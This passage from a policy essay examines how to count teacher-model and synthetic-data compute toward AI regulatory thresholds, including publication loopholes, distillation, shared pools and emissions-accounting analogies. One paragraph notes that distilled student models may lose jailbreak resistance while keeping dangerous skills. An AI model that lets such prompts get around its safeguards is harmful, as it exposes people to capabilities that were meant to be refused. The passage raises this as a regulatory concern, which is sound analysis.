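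If the Commission limited the exemption to text that a provider could not reasonably recognise as synthetic, the same text would count if a developer downloaded it from the publisher but not if a web crawl collected it. Developers would then have a reason to avoid learning where their data came from. These problems are a better argument for a broad exemption than the one the Commission gives.

Casper and colleagues also exempt open resources, partly because records of where open models and data came from are so inconsistent that precise figures are often impossible to find. But the same paper accepts estimates for closed models, so missing records alone don't justify counting the compute behind open resources as zero.

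For a documented dataset, even a rough estimate may be good enough. At 20 percent of peak speed, the rate PleIAs assumed for SYNTH, Cosmopedia's 10,000 GPU-hours come to about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. The generation formula gives only 6.5 × 10²⁰, since Mixtral, which generated the text, uses about 13 billion parameters on each token. The two estimates differ by a factor of about eleven, but even the higher one is less than 0.1 percent of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. This argument is much weaker for a mixture of unlabelled text from many models, because a developer would not know what to estimate.

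The other reason is that open resources set a "zero-effort floor" of widely available capabilities. The argument assumes that anyone can obtain the resource and that a threshold should identify models that exceed this floor. If so, the compute used to create the resource doesn't help identify those models.

A weakness of this argument is that few developers can afford the 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of its own compute that C needs, even though anyone can easily download the dataset. C has the same abilities whether its teacher's text is public or secret, so the text should count either way if a threshold is meant to track a fixed level of capability. The argument works better for a threshold meant to identify the most advanced models at a given time, such as the AI Act's, because public text can help competing models too. Even then, competitors need time to train on the text, and on the day it is published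 only the publisher has had a chance to do so.

### Publishing data to lower a count

These arguments are about data that a developer obtains from others, but the Commission's exemption also covers data the provider generated itself. The annex sets no minimum time that the data must have been public. In the hypothetical case, A's total is 3.8 × 10²³ or 1.18 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the text is kept private, depending on how much of the generation compute counts. Publishing the text reduces the total to 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, although A's training and abilities are unchanged.

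No student crosses the EU threshold in either case. But a student that used 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of its own compute and trained on all the kept text would exceed the threshold if the text were private, with a total of 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Publishing the text would bring the total below the threshold.

The effect would be much larger under the principles of Casper and colleagues, who also count the teacher's training. Their exemption covers the compute "used to produce open resources", which seems to include training the teacher that generated an open dataset. Without a further restriction, publishing the text would remove the whole pool of 10²⁵ FLOP from each student's total, even if the developer kept the teacher secret. A's total would fall from 1.018 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and C's from 1.36 × 10²⁵ to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

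At the chip price and speed used earlier, generating the text would cost about $1.4 million, and publishing it would give it to competitors for free. A company may still find this worthwhile if it avoids costly legal duties. The public also gains a useful dataset, so regulators may not want to discourage every such release. But the student's total would no longer include compute that its own developer used to improve it.

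### Counting a developer's own recent releases

To prevent this, Casper and colleagues propose an exception under which regulators could still count an open resource if the same developer released it recently, for example within six months before development of the new model began. They have in mind partly developed components, such as a base model that a company publishes and then continues to train, but the exception applies equally to datasets. How well it works depends on who publishes the data, when, and how much.

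Casper and colleagues define a developer to include companies in a formal partnership, so text that a partner publishes still counts. They also count purchases, including data that a company pays a supplier to generate and then release. But they acknowledge that the definition depends on a contractual agreement. Two companies with no contract could each publish a dataset and train on the other's, and neither would have to count the text it received. A regulator would have to prove that they had coordinated.

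A delay is easier to arrange. If the developer publishes the text in January and begins work on C in August, the text is more than six months old and C's total is 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Waiting would hold back a company with one urgent project, but a company that trains new models every few months can publish each dataset when it is ready and use it for a later model, so it may hardly have to wait.

The start of C's development is also open to dispute. Casper and colleagues include data curation in development, so text generated specifically for C would be part of C's development from the beginning, and releasing it later could not make it a pre-existing resource. The developer could reply that it generated the text for A and thought of C afterwards, in which case the text would count toward A instead.

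A partial release has different effects under the two approaches. Suppose the developer publishes 800 billion of the kept tokens and all 4 trillion discarded ones, but keeps the best 200 billion private. The Commission's guidelines do not address this case. Three readings seem possible for C, which trains on all the kept text:

| Generation compute counted | Amount (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Only the 200 billion private tokens | 4 × 10²² |
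| Those tokens and a proportionate part of the discarded text | 2 × 10²³ |
| All the text the teacher had to generate to find them | 10²⁴ |

On the most lenient reading, the developer removes 96 percent of the generation compute from C's total while keeping its most valuable text secret.

Under Casper and colleagues' principles, a partial release helps much less. The private text still depends on all of the teacher's training, so C's total would be about 1.28 × 10²⁵ FLOP even if the public part were old enough to be exempt. Publishing the last 200 billion tokens and waiting six months would reduce the total by another 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

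Regulators could drop the time limit and always count data that the developer or its partners generated. This would end the advantage of waiting and be practical, because a developer can keep records of the data it generates. But the developer would have to count an old public dataset that all its competitors could use without counting it.

### Data made in-house and data obtained elsewhere

This would conflict with Erben and colleagues' view that data made in-house and data acquired elsewhere should be treated equally. They regard the benefits of synthetic data, whoever generated it, as an efficiency gain like other improvements in data quality.

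The six-month exception creates such a distinction. Suppose a competitor downloads the text on the day of publication and trains a model identical to C. The competitor's total is 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while C's is 1.36 × 10²⁵, so the legal duty applies only to C. The difference is easier to accept because the publisher could use the text before anyone else and chose when to release it, but it is still awkward because the threshold is supposed to reflect what a model can do.

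The Commission distinguishes between public and private data. A provider must count the compute used to generate private data, whether it generated the data itself or bought it. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), an outside company, DatologyAI, prepared all the pretraining data for the Trinity models and generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens. Two of the models, Nano and Mini, trained on the same mix of 10 trillion tokens, which included the dataset of an earlier model. If such data is private, the models' provider must count that compute, though the supplier may be the only one who knows the amount.

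The amount of compute involved may be small. *It's All Training* cites evidence that using models larger than about 3 billion parameters to rewrite web text brings diminishing returns. A 3-billion-parameter model would need about 5 × 10²² FLOP to generate 8 trillion tokens, which is half a percent of the EU threshold.

The test Erben and colleagues propose avoids both distinctions by excluding all reusable synthetic data. Publishing a dataset therefore has no effect on a developer's compute count, but developers can still lower their counts by shifting work to data generation. Erben and colleagues would adjust the threshold to account for better data, but lowering it would also affect developers who use no synthetic data.

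### Charging the publisher, charging by the token, or only disclosing

Assigning all of a dataset's compute to its publisher requires no list of users. The publisher of the Portuguese dataset, for instance, could report its 14,400 kWh once, and later users would not have to report any of it. The amount is known when the dataset is finished and never changes. This method also assigns the compute to whoever decided to use it.

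This works less well for a threshold that applies to individual models. Some publishers, such as DatologyAI, may have no model of their own to add the compute to, so it would not be counted. If the publisher does have a model, that model's total could become very large. Adding all of SYNTH's generation compute to PleIAs's 594-million-parameter model would raise its total from 2,379 to 6,988 GPU-hours, while a competitor's identical model would need only 843. Such a publisher might prefer to keep its next dataset private and divide the compute among its own students.

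The alternative is to add a fixed amount of compute per token to every user's total. The publisher would state the rate on the dataset's page, and each developer would multiply it by the number of tokens it takes from the dataset. In the hypothetical case, a rate equal to the full generation compute is 10¹² FLOP per kept token. A's total is then 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP whether the text is public or private, so publishing it no longer lowers the count, at least compared with the lower reading of the Commission's rule. Identical student models also get the same total, regardless of who generated the text.

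The charges would not add up to the compute originally used, as the earlier proof about final and equal shares implies. A, B, C and an outside student identical to C would together be charged 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for text that took 10²⁴ FLOP to generate, and every further user would increase the sum. Setting a lower rate would require forecasting how many users there will ever be, which is even harder for a public dataset than for a private one.

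Actual rates would vary widely:

| Dataset | H100 GPU-hours per billion tokens |
|---|---|
| FinePhrase | 30 |
| SYNTH | 77 |
| Cosmopedia | over 400 |
| REWIRE | 880 |

Models trained on FinePhrase did better than those trained on REWIRE in tests by Niklaus and colleagues, so here the charge would favour the better dataset. But token counts depend on the tokenizer. PleIAs's smallest model uses a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens and the others about 65,000, and a smaller vocabulary usually splits the same text into more tokens. The publisher would therefore have to choose one way of counting. Users of mixtures such as SmolLM's training data would also need to know how much of each dataset the mixture contains.

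This effort would rarely change a legal result. Together, the four datasets in the table took about 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP at 20 percent of peak speed, which is less than 3 percent of the EU threshold.

Because these amounts are small, disclosing the use of a public dataset is better than adding its compute to a model's total. The AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In a more detailed report, developers could name each public dataset, its version, the number of tokens used and any published compute figure, and say when the dataset's origin is unknown. In the itemized reports that Casper and colleagues propose, the dataset would then be listed but add nothing to the total. If public datasets became much more compute-intensive, a regulator could start counting their compute without asking developers to reconstruct old records.

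Requiring disclosure alone would not stop a developer from publishing its own data to lower its count, but the regulator would be able to see when this had happened. The most practical rule for a threshold is therefore to count the compute used to generate data if the developer or its partners generated it, even after publication, and to require only disclosure for public data from others. Developers would have to calculate compute only for work they did or paid for. This would still treat them differently from competitors who download the same text, which Erben and colleagues want to avoid.

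## Whether the shares must add up to the original compute

If a dataset's publisher assigns every user a fixed amount of compute per token, the total assigned eventually exceeds the compute that went into the dataset. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the figures are for. The shares must add up to the original compute in an inventory, where counts are added together, but they don't have to when each model's count is only compared with a threshold.

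### True totals

The developer in the hypothetical case used 1.45 × 10²⁵ FLOP, of which 10²⁵ went into the pool and 4.5 × 10²⁴ into the three students' own training. Adding up the figures for individual models gives:

sum of figures = Σ (compute of each piece of work × number of models that count it)

Unless each piece of work counts exactly once, the total can only be right by luck. The result depends on how the students count the pool and on whether the list of models includes the teacher:

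| How the students count the pool | Sum for the three students (FLOP) | Sum with the teacher added (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.35 × 10²⁵ |
| In shares that add up to the pool | 1.45 × 10²⁵ | 2.35 × 10²⁵ |
| In full | 3.45 × 10²⁵ | 4.35 × 10²⁵ |

The last column adds the 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the teacher, since a company's list of models would normally include the teacher. The students' shares already contain that compute, so even an exhaustive rule gives a total that is 62 percent too high. If each student counts the pool in full, the total is three times the true one.

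A constant factor can't correct this error, because the error grows with the number of students. If D trains on the existing text and uses 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of its own, the developer's actual compute rises by 25 percent, but the sum of the students' full counts rises by 39 percent. Comparisons between companies also become misleading. A company that used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on three unrelated models would seem to have used less than this developer, although it used more.

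A developer can report an accurate total without dividing the shared compute by listing it once, on its own line, and listing only each student's own compute separately. Shares are necessary only if someone wants a figure for each model that includes teacher compute and can be added to the others without double counting.

### Whether one student's count should fall when another is trained

For thresholds, there is a good argument against requiring shares to add up to the original compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, explains that training compute is a proxy for a model's capability and the resulting risk. A student does not become less capable when the developer trains another one on the same data, so its count should not fall. But if shares always add up to the pool and identical students get equal shares, adding an identical student must reduce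 each one's share. Under the proportional rule, adding D reduced C's count from just above 10²⁵ FLOP to 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

D's arrival doesn't change C's parameters. A critic could answer that the AI Act is aimed at the most advanced models, and that a strong newcomer makes C less advanced by comparison. That would be a reason to raise the threshold for every model rather than to lower C's count, because a strong newcomer trained with a different teacher would have the same effect.

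Training more students could also increase the risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model merely because each took less compute to train. If they are right, a rule that lowers every student's count as the group grows reduces the counts when they should rise.

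However, thresholds are also meant to single out developers with large resources, which Erben and colleagues list among the advantages of counting compute. If three companies each pay a third of a teacher's cost, each has spent less than a company that paid the full cost itself, and dividing the pool in proportion to payment reflects that. This reason for dividing doesn't apply when one company owns all the students, since training D doesn't reduce what the company has already spent on the teacher.

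### How well compute tracks the capability of a student

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that compute is a proxy for capability. Even in ordinary training, compute predicts capability only loosely. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, prediction errors fall smoothly as compute grows, but practical abilities can appear suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and performance on it jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

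Later stages of training weaken the connection further. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. The additional training likely used less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. With that training and more time to process each question, o1 scored 77 percent on a set of difficult science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48 percent.

Distillation creates a different problem, because much of the compute behind a student's abilities went into another model. Counting all of BERT's training compute toward DistilBERT would raise DistilBERT's total from 3 to 103 percent of BERT's, which is much closer to the 97 percent of BERT's capabilities that DistilBERT kept. Busbridge and colleagues found that when a developer already has a teacher and the student's size is fixed, a larger compute budget should devote a larger share to producing the teacher's logits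 and a smaller share to training the student. The student's own compute then determines less of its quality.

But a student that matches its teacher's benchmark score may not have inherited everything the teacher's compute achieved. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) collects evidence that students can match a teacher's main score while losing other abilities, such as judging their own uncertainty or handling unusual inputs. It cites a study of code models which found that performance under adversarial attack fell by up to 285 percent more for students than for their teachers. The study also found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62 percent that accuracy tests did not reveal.

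These losses don't necessarily make a student safer. Wang's list includes resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A student could keep a dangerous skill but lose some of the teacher's ability to refuse to use it. A regulator couldn't detect this from any share of the teacher's compute, and so has reason to test the student itself.

### Counting the whole pool for a small student

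If the compute counted for a student model must not fall when other students are added, it can depend only on that student and the inputs it used. Counting the whole pool for every student meets this condition, but so does counting none of it or counting a fixed amount per token. The condition therefore rules out shares that are recalculated as students are added, but it doesn't establish that the whole pool should count.

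Counting the whole pool toward each student gives odd results. Student A, with 3 billion parameters, reaches 1.018 × 10²⁵ FLOP and crosses the threshold, while its teacher, with 100 billion parameters, stays below it at 9 × 10²⁴. Every student has a higher count than its teacher, though most students are weaker. The differences between students also shrink. C used 20 times as much compute of its own as A, but its total is only a third higher. And because the pool alone equals the threshold, any student would cross it, even one with 10 million parameters.

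A supporter could reply that a threshold is only a first filter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats crossing it as a trigger for further scrutiny, so counting A by mistake would lead to an unnecessary review, not a ban. But reviews take regulators' time. Erben and colleagues want thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and twenty small students of a single teacher could fill that list.

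Missing a capable student is also less serious under the AI Act than it might be elsewhere, because the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities or impact. Counting the whole pool as a precaution therefore seems hard to justify for a model like A.

A count meant to reflect capability could instead use the compute that ordinary training would need to produce an equally good model. With the threefold gain at the top of the range that Busbridge and colleagues report, each student's count would be three times its own compute:

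| Student | Own compute (FLOP) | Equivalent ordinary training (FLOP) | Own compute plus whole pool (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 × 10²³ | 5.4 × 10²³ | 1.018 × 10²⁵ |
| B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.16 × 10²⁴ | 1.072 × 10²⁵ |
| C | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.08 × 10²⁵ | 1.36 × 10²⁵ |

The middle column fits the purpose of a threshold best. Its figures stay the same however many students the developer trains, and they put only the largest student, C, above 10²⁵ FLOP. They are also the hardest to verify. C falls below the threshold if the gain is less than about 2.8, and a threefold gain is probably an overestimate because the teacher's text makes up only 5 percent of C's training data. Checking the gain directly would require training a second model with up to 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In practice, a regulator would have to publish a standard multiplier based on smaller experiments, which would be too high for some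 students and too low for others.

### How emissions reports handle the same overlap

Rules for reporting greenhouse gases already allow several companies to count the same emission. The GHG Protocol's *Corporate Value Chain Accounting and Reporting Standard* divides a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, scope 2 those from generating the electricity and other energy it buys, and scope 3 all others from its supply chain and the use of its products.

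When a power station burns fuel to run a household appliance, the emissions fall under scope 1 for the power company, scope 2 for the appliance's user, and scope 3 for both the manufacturer and the shop that sold it. Two companies may not report the same emission under scope 1, or under scope 2, but they may under scope 3. The GHG Protocol accepts this overlap because each company can reduce the emission in a different way. For example, the manufacturer can make the appliance more efficient, and the shop can stock more efficient models. Because of the overlap, nobody should add scope 3 figures across companies to find a region's total emissions.

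A student's own compute resembles scope 1 emissions, and the teacher's compute resembles scope 3. The precedent shows that overlapping figures can be useful as long as people know not to add them. But the emissions rules are meant to encourage reductions, not to measure what a product can do, so they don't show that a threshold should include the whole pool.

People do misread overlapping figures, though. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Myth busting* questions the common claim that scope 3 emissions are far larger than scope 1 and 2 emissions, because anything counted repeatedly will tend to look larger than something counted once. Likewise, if all three students report the whole pool, teachers will seem to use 6.7 times as much compute as students, when the true ratio is 2.2.

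The overlap also becomes unacceptable once money depends on it. According to the GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions*, companies that earn credits for reducing emissions should agree by contract on who owns each reduction, so that two of them don't claim the same one. Similarly, if a government taxed training compute and every student's developer paid tax on the whole pool, it would tax the teacher's compute three times.

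### Counting twice within one model

It can make sense to count a pool in several models' totals, but never twice in the same model's total. Suppose C trains on the teacher's text and later also trains on its logits. A report with a separate entry for each stage might list the teacher's training under both. C's total would then be 2.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 1.36 × 10²⁵, leaving aside the small amount of compute for the logits. The developer trained the teacher only once, so the extra 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP was never performed. Similarly, under the GHG Protocol, a company may report emissions that another company also reports, but may not count the same emission in two of its own scopes.

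Erben and colleagues apply this principle to merged models, which developers make by combining the parameters of several models into one. For models that share a base, they count the base's compute once and add only the compute used to specialise each model. Suppose a base model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and a developer uses 5 × 10²³ FLOP to specialise each of three copies, then merges them. The merged model's count is 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding the three models' full counts would give 1.95 × 10²⁵ FLOP and put the merged model above the threshold.

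The same reasoning applies to a student with two teachers built from the same base model. Erben and colleagues would not count the training of teachers that no longer change, but a rule that does count it should count the compute used to train the base model only once.

Combining models that have no common base is more contentious. A developer might use ten existing models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, as the parts of one mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest part, or 10²⁵ FLOP, because combining existing abilities doesn't necessarily create new ones. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way, but say they had seen no evidence of developers doing so. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* includes all the computation if the developer then trains the parts together, which gives at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither rule counts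 any FLOP twice. The results differ by at least a factor of ten because Erben and colleagues want to estimate capability, while the Frontier Model Forum adds up the computation.

### Students that become teachers

A student can itself write training text for a later model, and a count that includes teachers then has to go back more than one generation. In general:

count of a model = own compute + Σ (weight × count of each teacher)

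Suppose B first trains on the original teacher's text and then writes 500 billion tokens for C, which also trains on the original teacher's text. The pool now reaches C both directly and through B. The original teacher's count is the whole pool of 10²⁵ FLOP. B's writing takes 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is negligible. Excluding A, the developer has used 1.432 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total.

If every weight is one, B's count is 1.072 × 10²⁵ FLOP. C's count is 3.6 × 10²⁴ for its own training, plus 10²⁵ from the original teacher and 1.072 × 10²⁵ from B, for a total of 2.432 × 10²⁵. That is more than the developer has used on all its models together, so some compute has been counted twice. To avoid this, the developer has to list the separate pieces of work behind C and add each one once, as Erben and colleagues do with a shared base, which gives C a count of 1.432 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

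Smaller weights can keep the total right across models as well. Suppose the original teacher passes 40 percent of its count to B and 60 percent to C, and B passes half of its count to C. B's count is 7.2 × 10²³ + 4 × 10²⁴ = 4.72 × 10²⁴ FLOP, of which it passes on 2.36 × 10²⁴. The sum is correct only if each teacher subtracts what it passes on:

| Method | Original teacher | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
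| All weights one | 10²⁵ | 1.072 × 10²⁵ | 2.432 × 10²⁵ | 4.504 × 10²⁵ |
| Each piece of work once per model | 10²⁵ | 1.072 × 10²⁵ | 1.432 × 10²⁵ | 3.504 × 10²⁵ |
| Smaller weights, nothing subtracted | 10²⁵ | 4.72 × 10²⁴ | 1.196 × 10²⁵ | 2.668 × 10²⁵ |
| Smaller weights, passed amounts subtracted | 0 | 2.36 × 10²⁴ | 1.196 × 10²⁵ | 1.432 × 10²⁵ |

In the last row, 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of the pool reaches C directly and 2 × 10²⁴ reaches it through B, which keeps another 2 × 10²⁴. No compute is counted twice, because the two routes to C carry different parts of the pool. The total also stays correct in longer chains, as long as the fractions each model keeps and passes on add up to one. The total is too high if they add up to more than one, and too low if they add up to less, as happens when an amortization schedule is based on more students than are ever trained.

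Subtracting the compute credited to another model works for an inventory of compute but not for a compute threshold. When model C trains on model B's text, B's compute figure halves, even though B can still do everything it could before.

Counting errors compound over generations. Suppose each new model learns from all the earlier ones, and all use the same amount of compute of their own. If every teacher's count is added in full, at a weight of one, the count doubles with each generation, and the tenth model's count is 512 times its own compute. Counting each piece of work once gives the correct multiple, ten, but this also grows with every generation, until the ancestors' compute far exceeds the model's own. Smaller weights prevent this. If each model has one teacher, with a weight of one half, its count never reaches twice its own compute.

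Developers could easily exploit a rule that counted compute from only one generation back. If C trained only on B's text and the rule counted B's own compute but not that of B's teacher, C's total would be 4.32 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 1.432 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the rule counted all the compute behind C. Training on B's text could make C worse, since Wang cites evidence that rare cases disappear when developers repeatedly train models on generated data, but a developer close to a threshold might accept that.

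Yet tracing everything has no natural end. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a model that discovers a better design for its successors, and ask whether the successors should inherit its status under the law even if they need little compute themselves. Such a successor might not train on any tokens from the earlier model. A workable rule would need a cutoff, such as counting only teacher outputs that the developer knowingly trained on.

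### Two models that teach each other

If two models each learn from the other, each count includes the other one. For models X and Y, with weight a on what X takes from Y and weight b on what Y takes from X:

count of X = own compute of X + a × count of Y

count of Y = own compute of Y + b × count of X

Substituting one equation into the other gives:

count of X = (own compute of X + a × own compute of Y) ÷ (1 − a × b)

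If both weights are one, the denominator is zero and no finite count exists, because X's count includes Y's, which includes X's again. The equations have a sensible answer only if a × b is less than one. If X used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of its own, Y used 2 × 10²⁴, and both weights are one half, the counts are 9.33 × 10²⁴ for X and 6.67 × 10²⁴ for Y, which add up to twice the true total. Subtracting the half that each model passes on leaves 4.67 × 10²⁴ for X and 3.33 × 10²⁴ for Y, which add up to the original 8 × 10²⁴.

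DeepSeek's models show how the same compute can be counted twice. Casper and colleagues object that the published cost of V3, about $5.6 million, leaves out the cost of R1, which helped to teach V3. But R1 was built from V3's base model. If the version of R1 that taught V3 came from that base, adding R1's entire cost would bring V3's total to more than $11 million and count the base twice. Adding only the $294,000 for R1's later training gives about $5.9 million.

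Recording each stage of training separately removes the loop, because no stage can depend on work that comes after it. In such a record, DeepSeek trained the base model, then R1 from the base, then the final V3 on R1's outputs. The final V3 depends on all three stages, each of which happened once.

Separate stages are impractical when two models improve each other continuously. In a generative adversarial network, for example, one model learns to produce artificial images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. For such pairs, Erben and colleagues count the training and operation of both models. X and Y would then each have a threshold count of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but an inventory would list the pair once.

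### Reporting the whole pool and a share

Since one total cannot serve both purposes, a developer could report two. C's entry would list its own compute (3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP), the whole pool (10²⁵ FLOP) and C's share of the pool, such as an equal third. C's total is 1.36 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the whole pool is added and 6.93 × 10²⁴ FLOP if only the share is. A regulator could use the larger total as a warning that C depends heavily on another model, and anyone compiling an inventory could use the smaller one.

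The itemized reports that Casper and colleagues propose come close to this, though they do not include a share. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *What is GHG Accounting?* (2025) similarly argues that no single emissions figure is enough to hold companies accountable, track their progress, assess risks and credit them for reductions. It recommends several separate statements instead.

One drawback is that a law still has to specify which figure counts toward the threshold, so the disagreement about the whole pool remains. Companies would also tend to publicise whichever figure looks better. The share goes out of date when another student model is trained, unless the developer fixes it in advance and accepts that the shares may not add up to the original compute.

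An identifying number for each pool would be more useful than a share. If the figures for A, B and C all include the same pool number, anyone adding them up can count the pool once and get 1.45 × 10²⁵ FLOP, without choosing an allocation key or knowing how many more students will be trained. This works even if the students belong to different companies, provided the teacher's owner publishes the size of the pool. When a developer uses a teacher through another company's interface, that company usually doesn't publish the size.

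### Counting once per model family

Another way to avoid dividing the compute is to treat related models as one. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may want to regulate "model families" or developers, because reviewing several nearly identical models could be redundant, but they leave the details open. If the teacher and its three students form a family, the family's count is 1.45 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which includes the pool only once. A developer gains nothing by adding a sham student, because a new member can only raise the family's count.

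The difficulty is deciding which models belong to a family. A, B and C share a teacher, but each had its own pretraining run and could differ from the others as much as unrelated models do. DeepSeek's six distilled students could be grouped with R1, whose outputs they were trained on, or with the Qwen and Llama models they started from. A family can also cross the threshold just by adding models. A hundred small students, each with 10²³ FLOP of its own, would cross it even if none had remarkable capabilities.

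The Frontier Model Forum proposes a narrower rule: if several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, the developer would report only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months. This would save work, but it wouldn't settle how to count a shared teacher, because the developer must already know which variants exceed the threshold, and students with separate pretraining are not variants of one foundation model. The variant that scores best on a benchmark also may not be the most dangerous, because students inherit a teacher's safeguards unevenly.

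The European Commission's *General FAQ* takes a step toward treating a modified model and its original together. A company that modifies another company's model enough to become a provider has to document only its changes and new training data. The original provider's documentation covers the rest, so the second company doesn't have to describe the shared part again.

### Counting once per developer

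Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on the developer rather than on a model's compute. Their illustrative law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Epoch AI also mentions regulating organisations as a way to avoid arguments over which compute to count.

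This means that when one company owns all the models, it doesn't matter how a teacher's compute is divided, because moving work from a student to its teacher doesn't change what the company spends. If several companies share a teacher, their payments show what each spent. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a company's size changes more slowly than its training methods, so lawmakers would have to update the rule less often. They also point to small but capable models. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the larger o1 in mathematics and programming, yet probably took too little compute to cross the thresholds American lawmakers had proposed.

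Lawfare reports that American officials are considering a related idea, a self-regulatory organisation for AI whose rules would bind all developers of the most advanced models. The organisation would enforce the rules itself, and developers could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court.

The $1 billion limit would miss a small company with a capable student. At the chip price and speed used earlier, the whole project in the hypothetical case would cost about $20 million in compute, or 2 percent of the limit. A company that trained C on text bought from someone else's teacher would spend even less. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the exemption for small companies an advantage, but distillation lets those companies produce models that once required far more money. A limit on yearly spending could also miss a company that built an expensive teacher several years ago and has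 trained only cheap students since.

A developer covered by such a law would still have to choose which models to examine most closely. It could choose by testing A, B and C directly, without working out how much of the teacher's compute belongs to each.
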